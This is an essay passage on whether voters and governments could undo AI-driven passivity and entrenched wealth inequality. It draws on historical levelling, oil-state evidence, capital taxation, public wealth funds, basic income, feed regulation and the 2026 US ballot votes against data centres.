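The share of wealth that is inherited is a closer measure of what the pessimists fear, but it could be misleading for years. An AI boom creates new fortunes for founders and early employees, which lowers the inherited share even if nobody can become rich the same way later. Statisticians should also look at how recently the owners of large fortunes became rich. If almost all the new fortunes dated from the same few years, and hardly anyone made one afterwards, the route would be closing even though the inherited share was low.

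Parents' employment may be an early sign of how children still at school will fare as adults. Equitable Growth's *Rethinking U.S. economic mobility to study change within a generation* describes research in which children who moved to communities where more parents were finding work had better outcomes later in life, especially if they moved young. The people their families mixed with there mattered, as well as the community's wealth. If AI took jobs from many parents in one town, researchers could therefore expect worse prospects for its children long before those children had incomes to measure. But if AI mainly stops 22-year-olds from getting a first job, this sign would appear only years later, because most of them don't have children yet.

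## Could voters and governments reverse either outcome?

A society could recover from widespread passivity or a fixed distribution of wealth if its people still had the will and the means to change its laws. Societies have greatly reduced inequality before, but historians disagree about whether any did so peacefully.

### War, plague and home-ownership

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that four things have caused nearly all reductions in inequality since the Stone Age: mass-mobilisation war, violent revolution, the collapse of states, and plague. He explained the mechanisms to Stanford, his university. The Black Death killed about a third of the population but left fields and buildings intact, so labour became scarce and wages rose. During the Second World War, governments taxed the rich heavily and took charge of much of the economy. When a state collapses,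 everyone suffers, but the rich have more to lose. Scheidel doesn't rule out peaceful change, though he expects it to be slow.

Scheidel also credits war with much of the peaceful levelling that followed it, because wartime taxes later paid for welfare states. Iacono (2018), in *Book Review*, objects that inequality fell in Norway between 1892 and 1914, before either world war, and that Scandinavian unions grew more from changes in working life than from war. He also cites Finland from 1850 to 1900, a weaker example because a famine in the 1860s killed roughly one Finn in twelve.

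Wealth provides better evidence of peaceful levelling. The richest 1 per cent owned well over half of all private wealth in Western countries in the early twentieth century, and about 20 per cent in many Western European countries by the 1970s. Waldenström (2025), in *Position Paper on Wealth inequality and inheritance taxation*, points out that the share fell in much the same way in Sweden and Spain, which stayed out of both world wars. Sweden is the better case because Spain had a civil war. The share fell mostly because other people became richer, as they used rising wages to buy homes and build up pensions, rather than because the rich became poorer. Between 20 and 30 per cent of households owned their homes in 1900, and often 50 to 70 per cent did by the end of the century.

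AI that replaces human labour would weaken both peaceful and violent ways of reducing inequality. Home-ownership, plague and war reduced it largely because employers and armies needed people. If machines did the work and the fighting, revolution and state collapse could still destroy fortunes, but the only peaceful option left would be for governments to redistribute wealth or income.

### Do oil states neglect their people?

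Drago and Laine expect governments to lose interest in people whose work they don't need. Countries that live off oil provide a rough test of this, and the results differ for people's welfare and their political power.

In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Smith (2013) compared countries that first became rich in oil, gas or diamonds after 1950 with countries that remained poor in resources. The timing of these discoveries depended largely on drilling technology and luck, so it had little to do with how well a country was already governed. On average, the newly rich countries had higher incomes, more schooling and fewer infant deaths than they would otherwise have had. But their progress towards democracy stalled while other countries continued to democratise.

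Some rulers do neglect their people. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* (2021) links oil to worse child survival in dictatorships whose leaders don't expect to last long, because such leaders spend the money on their supporters rather than on public services. Researchers disagree about oil's average effect on health, and some have found higher infant mortality after giant oil discoveries. Still, Smith's results look more like Rudolf's comfortable, static society than like general neglect.

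Political scientists have argued about whether oil holds back democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over as much as two centuries and found no sign that it did. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the years before the late 1970s. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. Lall later filled gaps in the data statistically, and the results supported Andersen and Ross.

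In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied how governments changed after their countries' oil production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of 36 countries had become more democratic. Many countries democratised in those decades, so they also compared each country with the trend among the others. Fifteen years after the peak, democracy scores were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than that trend would predict. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests increased and elections became more competitive. This suggests that low taxes and generous spending had helped to discourage opposition. Oil production eventually falls, but AI revenue might never peak, so a government that depends on it might never face this pressure.

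Norway found oil and remained a democracy. In *Impact of oil richness for the Norwegian economy*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik attribute this to conditions that predated the oil: long-established democratic rule, a capable civil service, a strong labour movement, and enough groups represented in politics to stop any one of them from seizing the proceeds. Their cross-country study, *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, finds that resources raise incomes where institutions reward producing wealth and lower them where institutions reward grabbing it.

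Rich democracies would therefore start the age of AI with an advantage. Norway shows that a democracy can handle an oil windfall, but not that it could do so if the government no longer needed its citizens' work. Norwegians kept working after the oil arrived, and their government still taxes their wages and needs them to staff its hospitals and army.

### Taxing capital

Today's tax systems depend heavily on work. In the Netherlands in 2022, taxes on labour income came to 25.6 per cent of GDP, taxes on capital income to 4.3 per cent and inheritance tax to 0.2 per cent, according to Waldenström. If wages disappeared and GDP stayed the same, the Dutch government would need to raise about seven times as much from capital as it does now to replace the lost revenue.

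Trammell and Patel recommend a highly progressive global tax on capital, which they consider essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme after full automation. They think voters would accept such a tax more easily than they would now, because large incomes would no longer reward anyone's hard work. But in an economy that grows by building more machines, a tax that discourages saving permanently slows growth.

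The tax has to be global because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, after one raises its tax, puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, she will need more than eight years to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. If it earns 100 per cent, she will need less than one. A tax haven could also grow so fast that other countries would no longer dare to impose sanctions on it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but they call this hope tenuous.

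They particularly favour taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a "baby bonus" for every child. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other capital taxes do. Waldenström replies that wealthy families already avoid inheritance tax through trusts, gifts and foreign accounts, and that many countries have abolished it. He would tax profits and dividends instead. Land can't be moved abroad to escape tax, but natural resources, including land, earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, so a tax on them couldn't raise more than that.

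Albrecht's more basic objection is that even if every country charged the same tax, people could avoid it by saving less. Businesses would then have fewer machines, so each worker would produce less and wages would fall.

The earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 2 shows how large this effect might be. Owners stop adding machines when the return falls to 24 per cent, of which 21 points cover wear and obsolescence and 3 reward them for waiting. If the government takes half of the return above those 21 points, owners will need 6 points before tax to keep 3, and so a total return of 27 per cent. The capital stock settles about 31 per cent lower, and the wage falls from 0.784 to 0.735. The tax raises 0.041 per worker, which is less than the 0.049 each worker loses in wages, so workers would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue.

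This result assumes that owners won't save for a return below 3 per cent after tax. If many would accept 2 per cent, owners would bear more of the tax. The full effect would also take years, because owners can't quickly get rid of machines they have already built. Once labour was worth almost nothing, the tax could hardly reduce wages further, so a tax that hurt workers while they had jobs could still support them after they lost their jobs.

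Workers would therefore have the most to gain from the tax when they had the least power to demand it. A legislature could pass it early and have it take effect only if labour's share of income fell below a set level, but a later legislature could still repeal it.

### Giving everyone shares

A government could give everyone a stake in capital through a public fund, instead of taxing owners every year. A fund that held a fifth of all capital would receive 6 per cent of national income if capital earned 30 per cent of that income, and 16 per cent if AI raised capital's share to 80 per cent. The dividends it paid people would rise as wages became a smaller share of national income, without a new vote.

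Norway's oil fund is the largest example. It was worth roughly $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and it owns small stakes in thousands of companies around the world. The government spends part of the returns on public services rather than paying dividends to citizens, so Norwegians benefit only as long as politicians spend the money well.

Even a popular payment that has lasted for decades depends on the politicians in office each year. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and has sent nearly every resident a dividend each year since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help fill a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the cut was legal. The dividend in 2025 was $1,000.

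A government can also give people shares. A 2025 American law created investment accounts for children, known as Trump Accounts, with $1,000 from the government for each citizen born between 2025 and 2028. The money goes into funds that track the American stock market. Families have been able to add to the accounts since July 2026, generally up to $5,000 a year. If shares return 7 per cent a year, the government's $1,000 will be worth about $3,400 after 18 years. If a family also adds $5,000 every year, the account will hold more than $170,000. The accounts give poor children some capital, but could widen the gap between them and children whose parents can afford to contribute.

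Individual ownership also lets people sell their capital. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many poor people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using their capital to start a business.

Equal shares would give a family with no wages something to invest, though adding the same amount to everyone's wealth would not change anyone's rank.

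Whether the money goes to citizens or to the treasury may matter for democracy. Oil began to hold back democracy when governments took control of the revenue. A fund that pays people directly leaves rulers less to spend on an army or on their supporters, though rulers who controlled the army could still seize the fund.

### Basic income and basic compute

A basic income would pay everyone a regular amount whether or not they worked. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion, or roughly 13 per cent of GDP. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same payment would be easy to afford at 1.3 per cent of GDP, but people who lived on it would have fallen far behind everyone else. If the law instead set the total at 13 per cent of GDP, each person would receive about $120,000 a year.

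A basic income prevents poverty but gives people no control over production. They could spend the time it frees on activism or on entertainment. The income would increase mobility most if people could save part of it or use it to take risks that only children of rich parents can take now.

Some proposals would give people access to AI itself. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a slice of the computing power that runs advanced AI and could use it, sell it or donate it. This would help someone who needed legal advice or wanted to learn a trade, but it would do much less for someone competing with a large company. If Americans shared a tenth of the country's compute equally and one company owned a fifth, the company would have 680 million times as much as each person. People would have to pool their slices to compete.

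Public data centres could pool computing power. A California law passed in 2025 provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and other uses in the public interest, but only if the legislature funds the work. The hardware would need replacing every few years, so a single grant wouldn't keep the cluster competitive.

Governments could also require AI companies to serve all customers on published terms, as many countries require of telephone and electricity companies. This would address the fear that a company might refuse to sell its best model to potential rivals. But governments would have to allow exceptions for dangerous uses, and a company could use those exceptions as an excuse to refuse rivals. The rule also wouldn't cover a model that the company never put on sale.

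### Rules for feeds and companions

A society that shared its wealth fairly could still become passive. Design rules try to prevent this by changing how products hold people's attention. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken European law by not doing enough about the addictive effects of its endless scrolling, automatic playback and personalised recommendations.

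A pause gives a viewer with present bias a chance to act on her earlier plan. But a reminder every three hours would hardly have affected the adults in Fang's trial, since even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day with the chatbot. Rules about particular features also don't change the company's incentive. If a regulator bans automatic playback, the company can still make the next episode harder to resist.

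A regulator could instead target what companies optimise. It might require them to ask a random sample of users the next day whether they were glad of the time they had spent, and to give the answers some weight when training their software. This would discourage content that people regret, but not content they have come to love. The trials of warm and agreeable chatbots suggest that users would often say they were glad of the time they spent with AI companions. Adults may also object to a government deciding how much they should enjoy a product, and technology companies in the United States have challenged laws on feeds as restrictions on free speech.

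### What American voters did in 2026

The public seems willing to act so far. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to the CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters went against the data centres in 40 of the 41, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Senator Ed Markey warned that technology executives would receive a great many subpoenas from the new Congress.

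In Texas, Democratic candidates at every level campaigned on data centres, according to Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wants to end a state tax exemption for data centres that may cost about $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for halting construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. A community organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the state giving billions to data centres while it closed their schools.

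A national poll found wide support for regulation. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten American adults said the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. But few thought either party was better at handling AI, so voters who cared about the issue would have had trouble choosing whom to support.

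These votes are weak evidence that people could reverse a later loss of mobility or agency. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, attributes them to worries about electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds anger about pollution and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought such projects for years. A nearby data centre is visible and raises bills now, whereas a slow fall in the chance that a poor child will become rich isn't tied to a specific project that people can vote against.

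The measures also don't spread ownership. A company can build in another town or country, and if enough places refuse new data centres, the owners of existing ones may earn more because compute is scarce. That scarcity could protect some jobs for a while by keeping AI expensive.

Americans who voted in 2026 still had the sources of power that pessimists expect them to lose. Most households lived on wages, companies and armies needed people, and AI-made entertainment had not yet held a mass audience for long. The 2026 votes show that Americans will use political power while they have it. They can use it to pass laws that would be harder to pass later, but so far they have mainly used it to block construction projects.

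### Distraction and blocked ambition

Passivity and a fixed distribution of wealth could reinforce each other. A government funded by AI revenue could also afford to keep people comfortable, as oil states have done with low taxes and high spending. East Germans who could watch Western television were more content with their government, so entertainment, as well as money, may help keep people content.

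But people who see no way to move up may also rebel. In Tunisia, where graduates were more likely to be unemployed than people with less schooling, young people led the protests that brought down the government in 2011. Corruption and police brutality also drove those protests. AI could create a similar group by eliminating the entry-level jobs that people had spent years preparing for. They would have time, education and a grievance, and AI could help them organise.

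Even weak distraction might prevent a revolt. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people who each join a riot only after a certain number of others have. One person needs nobody, another needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 take part. If the person who needed one other stays home with an AI companion, only the first person riots, although the other 98 are as angry as before.

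The example also works in reverse, since one extra person in the right place can set off everyone else. A society could therefore look calm for years while it was close to an uprising. For the same reason, small average effects of entertainment on political activity, like those in the studies of television and social media, don't show whether entertainment would prevent an uprising.

Whether people could reverse either outcome may depend on when they protest. If ambitious people lose their prospects while employers and armies still need them, their protests could win a share of AI's wealth, but if entertainment absorbs them until machines can police the streets, they may protest too late. Trammell and Patel accept that a robotic army would make revolutions easier to suppress, but they think people could keep some power even when nobody needed their work, because the ability to cause destruction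 may remain widely spread. They compare deliberately preserving this power to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit. A society that relied on this power would have to let people threaten enough damage to be heard without letting them cause a catastrophe.

Researchers could look for signs of which tendency was stronger before either had run its course.

| What researchers could observe | If distraction keeps people quiet | If frustration is building |
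|---|---|---|
| Young people who fail to find a first job | They spend more time on AI entertainment and leave unions, parties and clubs | They join protests or back parties that promise to overturn the system |
| A popular feed or companion fails for several weeks in one region | Attendance at meetings and protests rises there | Attendance hardly changes, or was already rising |
| A government offers a few people money to start a business, chosen by lottery | Few apply, even though applying is easy | Far more people apply than the scheme can fund |
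| A government restores a basic income after a cut | Protests stop | Protesters go on to demand ownership or political power |

None of these signs would be conclusive alone. People also use the same apps to arrange protests, so an outage could reduce attendance even if entertainment had been keeping others at home. Low numbers of applicants might also mean that people were satisfied with their lives. Researchers could test this with an experiment like Chen and Yang's on foreign news, by paying a random group to attend a few council or union meetings and then stopping the payments. If many kept going, they had some interest in public life that their usual routines had not brought out. If nearly all stopped, satisfaction would be a more plausible explanation, though they might also have decided that the meetings couldn't change anything.
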